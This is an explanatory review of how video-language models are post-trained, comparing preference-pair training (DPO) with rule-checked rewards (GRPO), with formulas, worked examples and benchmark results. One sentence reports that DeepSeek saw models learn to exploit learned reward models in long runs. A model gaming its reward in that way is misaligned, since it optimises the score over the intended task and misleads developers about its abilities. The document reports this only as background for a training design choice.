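# Checkable rewards versus preference pairs for training video reasoning models

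## Background: video-language models and the two ways of training them

A video-language model is a language model that takes sampled video frames and text as input and answers in text. For example, when given a cooking clip and asked what the cook adds after the onions, it writes an answer, often after writing out its reasoning. Developers first train the model on very large collections of text, images and video, then tune it on a much smaller set of example answers. Many add a last stage that trains the model on rankings or scores of answers instead of answers to copy.

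That last stage has taken two main forms. The older form trains on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with one marked as better. In the newer form, the model writes several answers to a question, a short program scores each one against a stored correct answer, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Since early 2025, many groups working on video have adopted the newer form. Its benefit depends on how much of a video task a program can check and on whether a model can pass the check without using the frames.

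### Frames and visual tokens

Most current systems have the same three parts, which *Video-LMM Post-Training* (Tang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes as the dominant design. A vision encoder turns frames into lists of numbers. A small connecting network converts those lists into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the question. The units of that sequence are called tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches of the picture in video.

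The number of tokens used per frame determines how much of a video reaches the model. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba, the encoder cuts frames into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, treats two consecutive frames as one unit, and merges four neighbouring squares into one token, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). Each visual token therefore covers 28 by 28 pixels across two frames. *The Potential and Limitations of Vision-Language Models for Human Motion Understanding* (2025), a study of stroke rehabilitation videos, gives the count for eight frames of 704 by 1088 pixels. After slight resizing, the frames form four pairs of 3,900 squares each, and these 15,600 squares merge into 3,900 tokens.

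Eight frames cover about a third of a second of ordinary footage. At the same resolution, one minute of video at 30 frames a second would need roughly 880,000 tokens. The newer Qwen3-VL accepts up to 256,000 tokens at once, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), so even it could not process every frame of that minute together. Developers therefore shrink the frames and skip most of them.

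Reinforcement learning tightens the limit further, since the model has to generate many answers for every video. *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025) capped training at 16 frames per video for efficiency, a common figure in this line of work. It also capped resolution, so a whole video comes to about 1,000 visual tokens at most. Sixteen frames are about four seconds apart when spread over a one-minute clip and nearly four minutes apart over an hour.

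To gauge how much is lost between sampled frames, Zhao, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Tokenize Moments, Not Frames*, measured how quickly the frames of a video stop resembling each other. In long videos, frames two to three seconds apart were about as dissimilar as frames from different videos. If gaps of more than two seconds count as sparse, 16 frames are sparse for any video longer than 32 seconds, and even 256 frames are sparse for an hour-long video, where they fall 14 seconds apart.

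Pairing frames also loses information. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen-type encoders apply nearly identical weights to the two frames of a pair, so each token holds roughly their sum. This does little harm when the frames are neighbours, but it blends two unrelated scenes when they are many seconds apart. Encoding each frame separately doubled the token count and raised accuracy on sparsely sampled videos by 2.4 to 3.8 percentage points on three models.

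Developers can also lower the resolution of each frame to fit in more frames. *Rethinking Long-Video Efficiency* (2026) compares 16 frames at full resolution, 64 at half and 256 at a quarter, all within about 5,760 tokens. Many small frames did better than a few sharp ones. This may not hold for every model design. On densely sampled videos, Zhao and colleagues found that InternVL, an open model family whose encoder expects one fixed picture size, lost less accuracy from dropping frames than from shrinking them.

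Recent models take in far more than 16 frames. MOSS-VL was trained on up to 2,048 frames per video, and the released version uses 256 by default (*MOSS-VL Technical Report*, 2026). Findings from 16-frame training runs therefore come from a partly outdated setting.

The model also needs to know when each frame occurred, because frame order alone doesn't give the time in seconds. Qwen2.5-VL encodes the time in the position numbers attached to its visual tokens. Qwen3-VL replaces this with a written timestamp, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames, because the position numbers became very large and sparse on long videos and the scheme needed training data at many frame rates. MOSS-VL puts a timestamp before every frame. Knowing the time matters most for temporal grounding, the task of finding when the event described in a sentence starts and ends.

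### Supervised fine-tuning and the wish for a further stage

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate given answers word by word. Write $x$ for the prompt (the video and the question) and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the given answer. The loss, the quantity that training lowers, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to token $y_t$ of the given answer after the prompt $x$ and the answer's earlier tokens $y_{<t}$. Alibaba's team used about two million entries for Qwen2.5-VL, half of them plain text and half with images or video. To teach reasoning, developers include in the given answer the text a model writes before its final answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought.

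SFT works well for teaching a format or a style, but its formula weights every token equally. A model that writes "left" instead of "right" in an otherwise perfect copy is therefore penalized for only one token among many, even though its answer is wrong. The formula also has the model predict each token after a correct beginning, so in training it gets no practice recovering from its own mistakes. Tang and colleagues similarly argue that when a model learns from reasoning traces in a fixed format, it imitates the steps in its data, errors accumulate along the way, and the skill transfers poorly to harder cases.

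Someone also has to write the answers, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. Preference training started from that observation.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

The first widely used method of this kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers fit a separate reward model to human comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with a single loss. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other, without a separate reward model:

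$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left( \log \sigma \left( \beta\, h(y_w) - \beta\, h(y_l) \right) \right), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The symbols have the following meanings.

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the other one ("l" for loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the stored set of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it.
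- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the model as it stood after SFT.
- $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
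- $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how closely training holds the model to the reference. A larger value holds it closer.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The derivation rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of someone preferring the first answer to the second is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. Suppose the aim is a high reward with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The best possible model $\pi$ then satisfies

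$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. In the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, and the language model itself takes the place of the reward model.

At the start $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes 0.14, $\sigma$ gives 0.53, and the loss falls to 0.63. The gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

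The loss depends on which of the two answers is preferred, not on whether the preferred answer $y_w$ is correct. The pairs also stay fixed during training. In the original recipe, the SFT model generates both answers and people mark the better one, but video researchers have also built pairs in other ways.

Feng and colleagues started Video-R1 from Qwen2.5-VL. That model had already had preference training, in a DPO stage after SFT, but only on text and images, not video.

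### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A verifiable reward is a score computed by a fixed rule from the model's output and a stored correct answer. For a multiple-choice question, the rule can simply give 1 for the right letter and 0 for any other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model samples its own answers and is updated using these scores. Each question needs a known answer, but nobody has to write an example answer or compare two.

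A score alone does not determine how much to adjust the model. A reward of 1 should change the model little on a question it always gets right, and much more on one it nearly always gets wrong. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, handles this by comparing the reward with the expected reward, which a second network predicts. That network is typically about as large as the language model, so training requires much more memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the second network. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO uses the average score as the expected reward.

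1. The current model, frozen for the moment as $\pi_{\text{old}}$, writes $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$ to a question $q$. DeepSeek used 64 answers per question for DeepSeekMath. Feng and colleagues used eight.
2. The reward rule gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage of the answer, and every token in the answer receives the same one:

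$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. The algorithm adjusts the model to increase the following quantity:

$$\mathcal{J} = \text{mean}_i \left( \text{mean}_t \; m_{i,t} \right) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad m_{i,t} = \min \left( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \right)$$

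Here $m_{i,t}$ is the contribution of token $t$ in answer $i$. The formula averages it over the tokens of each answer and then over the $G$ answers, and training averages the result over many questions. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$. It starts at 1 and changes as training updates the model. The clip limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, making a token in a good answer more likely stops improving the objective once its probability has risen by 20 percent, and making a token in a bad answer less likely stops improving it once its probability has fallen by 20 percent. If the algorithm makes only one update per batch, as in DeepSeekMath, the ratio is still 1 when that update is computed, so the clip has no effect.

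The last term penalizes drift from the reference model. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. DeepSeek estimates it at each token as $u - \log u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise.

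GRPO settings vary a great deal between projects. DeepSeekMath used a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.04, the company's later reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, and the recipe in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration. Two papers with "GRPO" in their titles can therefore use different training procedures.

### A worked example with eight answers

Suppose a model answers a four-option question about a clip eight times. Two answers end in the right letter and earn 1. The other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.25)/0.43 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the variance arrives at +1.62 and -0.54.)

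The update then makes every token of the two correct answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, including the reasoning tokens. If a correct answer rests on a misreading of the clip or on a guess, its reasoning gets the same +1.73 as careful reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the advantages for rewards of 1 and 0. If the success rate is $p$, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. If six of the eight answers had been correct, these values would have been +0.58 and -1.73. GRPO mainly reinforces the rare successes on hard questions and mainly penalises the rare failures on easy ones.

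When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, so the question contributes no advantage. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses a later variant, DAPO, which filters out such groups. Subtracting the mean also removes any reward that all the answers share. For example, many systems add a small format reward for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, and once every answer complies, that reward no longer affects the update.

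Scores can also fall between 0 and 1. Temporal grounding is usually measured by temporal IoU (intersection over union), the length shared by the predicted and true time spans divided by the total length they cover together. These scores go through the same steps as scores of 0 or 1.

### Where checkable rewards came from

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term RLVR in *Tülu 3* for the final training stage of an open text-only model, after SFT and DPO. The idea was older, and they pointed to earlier work that had trained models on answer matching or on the results of running code. They trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following, giving a reward of 10 for a verifiably correct answer and 0 otherwise. In that stage, their largest model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 59.9 to 67.3 percent.

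GRPO originally used scores from a learned reward model, in DeepSeekMath. The algorithm and the source of the reward are separate choices, and *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) popularized combining GRPO with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, this way, with rewards for correctness and format and no SFT beforehand. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs. For general requests where no rule applies, however, it trained the finished R1 with a reward model fitted to 66,000 preference pairs.

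Training with checkable rewards reached video models in the spring of 2025. In March, Feng and colleagues released Video-R1, which was trained mostly on questions with checkable answers. Time-R1, which is rewarded for finding the right time span in a video, appeared around the same time. The Qwen-VL family shows the same change. Qwen2.5-VL, from February 2025, finished its training with DPO, while Qwen3-VL, from November, went through SFT and a stage of learning from stronger models before finishing with reinforcement learning.

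### The benchmarks

Seven test sets recur in the evidence on video.

- Video-MME is a broad test of video understanding that includes long videos; researchers often run it without subtitles.
- VideoMMMU tests whether a model can acquire knowledge from professional videos in several disciplines.
- MMVU tests expert-level understanding of videos from specialist subjects, and has a multiple-choice part that is easy to score.
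- MVBench covers a wide range of perception and reasoning tasks on short clips.
- TempCompass, also built on short clips, tests whether a model grasps how things change over time, such as direction, speed and the order of events.
- VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning from video, for example which way to turn on a route from a bookshelf to a bathroom sink.
- Charades-STA tests temporal grounding. A common score is R1@0.7, the share of sentences for which the model's first predicted span reaches a temporal IoU of at least 0.7.

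Feng and colleagues class VideoMMMU, MMVU and VSI-Bench as reasoning benchmarks, and Video-MME, MVBench and TempCompass as general ones. Video length doesn't follow that grouping. By Zhao and colleagues' two-second criterion, 32 frames from a typical TempCompass or MVBench clip contain five or six distinct moments, so many are near-repeats. All 32 frames from a typical Video-MME video are distinct, so leaving any of them out loses a moment. Charades-STA is also sensitive to sampling, because a model can hardly place an event boundary between frames it never received. In *GroundVTS* (2026), a version of Qwen2.5-VL tuned for grounding lost much of its accuracy as the sampling rate fell from two frames a second to one every five seconds.

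## Training runs that use preference pairs

Human comparisons are expensive. *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier project on image models paid $3,000 for 10,000 of them. Clips also take longer to watch than pictures, so groups working on video have used models to make the pairs. In 2024 they mostly asked a model to pick the better of two answers. From 2025 several groups instead altered the video so that one of the two answers would probably be worse.

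### Judges that work from a written description

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Large Multimodal Models for Videos using Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, used the older two-step method, with a separate reward model and PPO. Their system, VLM-RLAIF, has an SFT model write two answers to a question about a video and judge which is better. The model's vision encoder was designed for single images and is poor at capturing events over time, so they cut each video into three clips, had the model caption each one, and added the captions to its input for judging. They fitted a 13-billion-parameter reward model to 40,000 of these judgments and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model.

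Accuracy rose by 9 to 13 percentage points on three sets of video questions with short answers. On a separate benchmark that rates answers for correctness, the score rose from 2.79 to 3.26 when the judge had no captions, and to 3.63 with all three, so the captions account for less than half of the improvement. Ahn and colleagues say the method is limited mainly by the quality of the model's own feedback, and they did not test temporal reasoning.

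Zhang and colleagues doubted that such a model could tell whether its own answers were factually right. For LLaVA-Hound-DPO, they had the judge read a caption instead of watching the video. OpenAI's vision model GPT-4V wrote captions for 900,000 videos, using ten frames from each. The group fine-tuned a model with the Video-LLaVA design on questions and answers that ChatGPT had written from some of these captions. This model then answered 20,000 questions six times each, and ChatGPT scored every answer from 1 to 5 using the question, a reference answer and the caption. For each question, the group paired a preferred answer scoring at least 3 with a rejected answer scoring below 3. They dropped questions whose answers were all on one side of that cutoff, which left about 17,000 pairs. The scoring cost less than $20.

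DPO on these pairs raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 62.65 to 70.75 percent. ChatGPT also grades those benchmarks, and the same trained model averaged 82.0, 70.8 or 77.6 percent depending on which of three ChatGPT versions graded it. The gain over the SFT model varied less, from 7 to 10 points.

Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark, which has longer answers, is even closer to the training signal. Its answers are graded by the same ChatGPT version that scored the training answers, and a score of 3 or more counts as correct, the same threshold that separated preferred from rejected answers. On the part drawn from ActivityNet, a collection of videos of human activities, accuracy rose from 66.6 to 76.6 percent, while the mean score rose only from 3.05 to 3.18. Raising a tenth of the answers from 2 to 3 would have roughly the same effect.

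The obvious weakness is that the judge is not given the video. If a caption leaves out an event, the judge has no evidence about it beyond the reference answer. To test the use of captions in place of video, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V score answers to 490 questions directly from the frames. Its scores correlated only moderately with ChatGPT's (0.47), though the two agreed on which answer was better in over 70 percent of cases, excluding ties.

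Preference labels can still be unreliable when the judge sees the video. *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,100 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, both with long reasoning and of similar length. With the video as input and a majority vote over eight runs, GPT-5.2 picked the right answer 62.9 percent of the time. Most open models stayed below 55 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent. Many judges also favoured an answer because of its position. GPT-5.2's rates of choosing the first and second answers differed by 20 percentage points. The answers come from much stronger models than Zhang and colleagues had, so these pairs are probably harder to judge, but a current video model is still a weak source of labels for them.

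### Altering the video to get a worse answer

*Temporal Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TPO, a method that ranks a model's answers by which video frames the model was shown. TPO selects a segment of a video, captions its frames, and has GPT-4o-mini write questions from the captions. Suppose the segment shows a cook adding garlic after the onions, and the question is what goes in after the onions. The model first answers from the segment's frames, and TPO uses this as the preferred answer. For the rejected answer, the model responds to the same question with worse evidence, either frames from elsewhere in the video, such as the washing-up, or a random subset of the segment's frames.

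The ranking can still be wrong, because the model may misread the right frames or guess well from the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini therefore removes pairs where the rejected answer is better, the preferred answer is false or the question is ambiguous. It works from captions alone, so this step again relies on a judge that can't see the video, though only to filter pairs.

Li and colleagues trained two 7B models, LongVA and LLaVA-Video, on 10,000 preference pairs each. They collected 8,000 new videos for LongVA and reused part of LLaVA-Video's SFT data for LLaVA-Video. They tested on Video-MME and two other benchmarks for long videos, LongVideoBench and MLVU. LongVA's accuracy on Video-MME without subtitles rose from 52.6 to 55.1 percent.

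Their comparisons suggest where the gain comes from. SFT on only the preferred answers brought LongVA to 53.9 percent on Video-MME, about half of TPO's improvement. On MLVU the same SFT added only 0.1 points, against 2.9 for TPO, so nearly all of the gain there depended on the contrast with rejected answers. Without the filter, TPO reached only 53.6 percent on Video-MME, and pairs made from the same videos by Zhang and colleagues' method gave 53.7 percent. An equal mix of irrelevant and incomplete clips beat either kind alone on all three benchmarks.

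*TEMPLE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the order of events. Qwen2-VL captioned each video clip by clip and combined the captions into one description, which became the preferred answer. For the rejected answer, it combined the captions after some had been dropped, shuffled or reversed. A difficulty setting $r$ controls how heavily the captions are altered. When clips are dropped, only one in $r$ remains, so a video of 16 clips keeps one clip at $r = 16$ and eight at $r = 2$. Training used 25,540 pairs, ordered from the most obvious alterations to the subtlest.

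This pipeline needs no outside language model to write or filter the answers. It also departs from usual practice by running DPO before SFT. Li and colleagues argue that a model should learn to match text to frames before it learns to follow varied instructions. They report that this order worked better than the usual one, particularly on tasks that depend on fine temporal detail.

### When the preferred answer also becomes less likely

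The DPO loss depends on how likely the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall while the model becomes less likely to write either. Suppose training cuts the preferred answer's probability to half its original value and the rejected answer's to an eighth. The ratio between them grows by a factor of four, so the loss falls just as much as if the preferred answer's probability had doubled and the rejected answer's had halved. But the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

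In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good answers, such as paraphrases, but in their experiments on text models it often moved to worse ones. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and the probability of "Yes" rose. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent.

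Their analysis traces the effect to pairs whose two answers look alike to the model. The update pushes along the difference between the answers' internal representations. If the two have much in common, the common part cancels, and the remainder can point towards some third answer. They measure the similarity as

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

where $H^+$ is the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the tokens of the preferred answer, $H^-$ is the same sum for the rejected one, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A higher score means a more similar pair. Removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an SFT term on the preferred answers.

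This finding is relevant to the altered-video methods. In TPO, the same model answers the same question twice, sometimes from overlapping frames, and the last stage of *TEMPLE* deliberately uses the subtlest differences. Such pairs might score high on CHES, but similar wording alone doesn't establish that they do. TPO adds an SFT term to its loss, a remedy that Razin and colleagues found less effective than filtering.

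In *LEANPO*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for displacement in a video model. Under DPO, the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses fell more steeply in LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B than in the text model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers suspect that redundant video content makes the problem worse, but comparing two different models can't establish that.

Their method, LeanPO, changes both the reward and the pairs. In place of DPO's ratio to a reference model, the reward of an answer $y$ is its average log probability per token under the model in training:

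$$r(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Training raises $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the other answer's. For some pairs, the method also gives a small weight to the opposite ranking, to allow for wrong labels.

Wang and colleagues make the preferred answer by showing the model the video, the question and the true answer as a hint, then asking it to improve its draft. They generate the rejected answer from a distorted version of the video, without the hint. They built pairs this way from 17,000 items in Zhang and colleagues' data.

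LeanPO raised LLaVA-NeXT-Video's accuracy on Video-MME from 38.8 to 43.6 percent. Ordinary DPO reached 41.4 percent on Zhang and colleagues' pairs and 42.4 percent on LeanPO's pairs, so better pairs and the new objective each contributed about a point. The preferred answer's reward also stayed steadier during training. The new objective still depends on the difference between the averages for the preferred and rejected answers, so it doesn't prevent both averages from falling.

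| System | Reported by | Pairs | 7B base model | Accuracy before and after, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-RLAIF | Ahn and colleagues | 40,000 | Own SFT model | MSVD-QA 67.2 → 76.4; MSRVTT-QA 52.4 → 63.0; ActivityNet-QA 44.1 → 57.3 |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | Zhang and colleagues | 17,000 | Own SFT model (Video-LLaVA design) | MSVD-QA 75.7 → 80.7; MSRVTT-QA 58.7 → 70.2; TGIF-QA 53.5 → 61.4 |
| TPO | Li and colleagues | 10,000 | LongVA | LongVideoBench 51.3 → 54.2; MLVU 58.8 → 61.7; Video-MME 52.6 → 55.1 |
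| TPO | Li and colleagues | 10,000 | LLaVA-Video | LongVideoBench 58.2 → 60.1; MLVU 70.8 → 71.1; Video-MME 63.3 → 65.6 |
| LeanPO | Wang and colleagues | 17,000 | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | LongVideoBench 40.1 → 44.0; MLVU 43.4 → 45.1; Video-MME 38.8 → 43.6 |
| LeanPO | Wang and colleagues | 17,000 | LLaVA-Video | LongVideoBench 58.5 → 58.9; MLVU 62.6 → 63.3; Video-MME 59.4 → 59.9 |
| LeanPO | Wang and colleagues | 17,000 | Qwen2.5-VL | LongVideoBench 59.0 → 59.1; MLVU 61.5 → 61.7; Video-MME 58.9 → 61.7 |

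The large gains in the first two rows come from weaker models and from open-ended answers that a language model graded. On multiple-choice tests, which are graded mechanically, every gain in the table is under 5 points and several are under 1. Differences in test setup can change scores by as much. For example, LLaVA-Video without preference training scores 63.3 percent on Video-MME in Li and colleagues' paper but 59.4 percent in Wang and colleagues' paper, where the TPO version scores 59.1 percent, slightly below its base model.

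### Pairs that go stale

In all of these runs, the pairs stayed fixed once training began. As the model changes, it stops writing answers like the ones in the pairs, so training targets mistakes the model may no longer make. LLaVA-Hound-DPO's accuracy peaked after about 350 of roughly 420 training steps, which fits this explanation, although overfitting would produce the same pattern.

The usual way to keep preference pairs from becoming outdated is to make new ones during training. *ISR-DPO* (Ahn, Choi and colleagues, 2024) starts from Zhang and colleagues' SFT model and preference data. In each round, the latest model answers the same 17,000 questions twice and judges its own answers, and DPO on the resulting pairs produces the next model. Accuracy on MSRVTT-QA was 69.8 percent after the first round, 76.0 after the fifth and 78.7 after the ninth. Some of this gain may come from the additional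 training rather than the newer pairs. The published ablations don't separate the two, because they vary the judge's input and not the age of the pairs. GRPO avoids outdated answers more directly by sampling new ones for every batch.

Repeated self-judging can also make answers wordier, because language-model judges tend to favor longer answers and each round passes that bias on to the next model. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, a one-sentence answer about lip gloss had grown by the ninth round into a paragraph with details irrelevant to the question. They call this "verbosity hallucination".

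To keep its judgments focused on the video, the judge was given a description of the clip that the model rewrites each round. With the description, the judge's agreement with human raters on 100 questions rose from 59 to 75 percent, and the answers became shorter. The description had a smaller effect on accuracy. On a version of MSRVTT-QA with longer answers, nine rounds took the model from 68.2 to 75.4 percent with the description and to 73.4 percent without it. Most of the gain was therefore possible with a judge that agreed with human raters only 59 percent of the time. Weak labels may be enough, or the language model that grades the benchmark may share some of the judge's preferences.

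### Pairs that differ in style more than in truth

Two answers can differ in length and other features without either being more accurate. In two experiments, using reference answers as the preferred answers did not improve accuracy, even though they are the most reliable. When Zhang and colleagues paired them with the model's own answers as the rejected ones, accuracy fell about 3 points below the SFT model's. Wang and colleagues paired reference answers with rejected answers from Zhang and colleagues' data, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 38.7 percent on Video-MME after DPO, compared with 38.8 percent before.

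Wang and colleagues also found that the model assigned reference answers a lower average probability than any other kind of answer they tested, including hallucinated ones. A likely explanation is that phrasing that isn't the model's own marks the preferred answer so clearly that the model can learn to tell it from the rejected one without learning anything about the video.

TPO, TEMPLE and LeanPO reduce this difference by having one model write both answers, but they may not remove it. LeanPO prompts the model a second time to enrich its draft, so preferred answers may still be recognizable by their detail.

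Wei and colleagues control for style more directly in the 35,000 video pairs they built to train judges. Two versions of Qwen3-VL answer questions with known answers, four times each. A small language model extracts each final answer and checks it against the known one, so correctness alone decides which answer is preferred. The pipeline then discards pairs whose answers differ greatly in length, and answers whose reasoning contradicts their conclusion. An 8B judge that scores each answer separately, trained on these pairs and 210,000 image pairs, reached 63.8 percent on their benchmark, slightly above GPT-5.2. This approach works only for questions with known answers, and for those GRPO can use the correctness check as a reward without forming pairs.

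## What analysis of the two signals predicts

When a question has a known answer, developers can use the answer to build preference pairs or to score the model's own responses. They can work out many of the consequences of that choice with some arithmetic before training a model.

### Fresh answers, exploration, cost and labels

With fixed pairs, DPO depends on the answers sampled when the set was built. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has a single best solution for a given set of preferences, reference model and sampling method. Sampling the answers differently therefore generally leads to a different model. Because GRPO samples new answers for every batch, it should suffer less from likelihood displacement, the loss of probability to answers outside the pair. If an update shifts probability to a bad third answer, GRPO soon samples that answer in a group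 and scores it 0, a correction that fixed pairs don't provide.

But GRPO can only reinforce right answers that the model already produces sometimes. If a model gets a question right 5 percent of the time, a group of eight answers has a 34 percent chance of containing at least one right answer, and a group of 64 has a 96 percent chance. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) points out that a fixed group of eight can be too small for a hard question and larger than necessary for an easy one. Preference pairs don't have this limit, because the preferred answer can come from a person or a stronger model. But the experiments with reference answers suggest that the model may then learn little more than to recognize a style different from its own.

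GRPO also takes more compute per update. DPO runs the model over two finished answers, while GRPO must first generate a whole group of answers token by token, which *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) identifies as a major part of training compute across scales. Smaller groups take less compute but make training noisier. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), training fluctuated more with two answers per question than with four or eight. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compares groups of 4 to 32 on 7B models. The models learned the most from each question with groups of 32, but small groups were more efficient when compute was limited.

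One stored answer is enough to check any number of sampled answers, whereas each preference pair needs its own comparison. But a wrong stored answer can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in seven of eight samples, and the stored answer is wrong and matches the eighth. The eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven correct ones get -0.38 each. The fewer sampled answers match a wrong label, the larger the advantage each matching answer gets. DPO has a similar weakness, since its gradient gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the opposite order from the label.

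### The contrast that GRPO and DPO share

Despite these differences, the two methods make the same kind of update. Leave aside clipping, the drift penalty and the averaging over answer length, and write $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ for the change in the model's parameters that makes answer $y$ more likely. The updates are then

$$\text{DPO:} \quad \beta\, \sigma\left(\beta h(y_l) - \beta h(y_w)\right) \left( \nabla \log \pi(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l) \right)$$

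$$\text{GRPO:} \quad \sqrt{p(1-p)} \left( \text{mean}_{\text{right}} \nabla \log \pi(o) - \text{mean}_{\text{wrong}} \nabla \log \pi(o) \right)$$

where $p$ is the share of right answers in the group. The GRPO line follows from the advantages for rewards of 1 and 0. A share $p$ of the answers has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which multiplies out to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the wrong answers come to the same total with a minus sign. Both methods raise good answers against bad ones. DPO compares one with one. In GRPO, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also derives, the difference of means is a contrast over every right-wrong pair in the group, which makes 12 pairs if two of eight answers are right.

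The weight on DPO's gradient depends on how the model ranks the two answers in a pair. For GRPO, the weight is 0.5 when half the answers in the group are right, 0.33 when one in eight is, and zero when all or none are.

In *It Takes Two*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how much group size matters by training text models on mathematics with groups of two answers. Each group either forms one pair, with advantages of +1 and -1, or contributes nothing. On average, these models reached 98.1 percent of the performance of models trained with groups of 16, using an eighth of the generated answers and about a fifth of the training time. Wu and colleagues argue that the extra noise is manageable because a batch can hold more questions when each has fewer answers.

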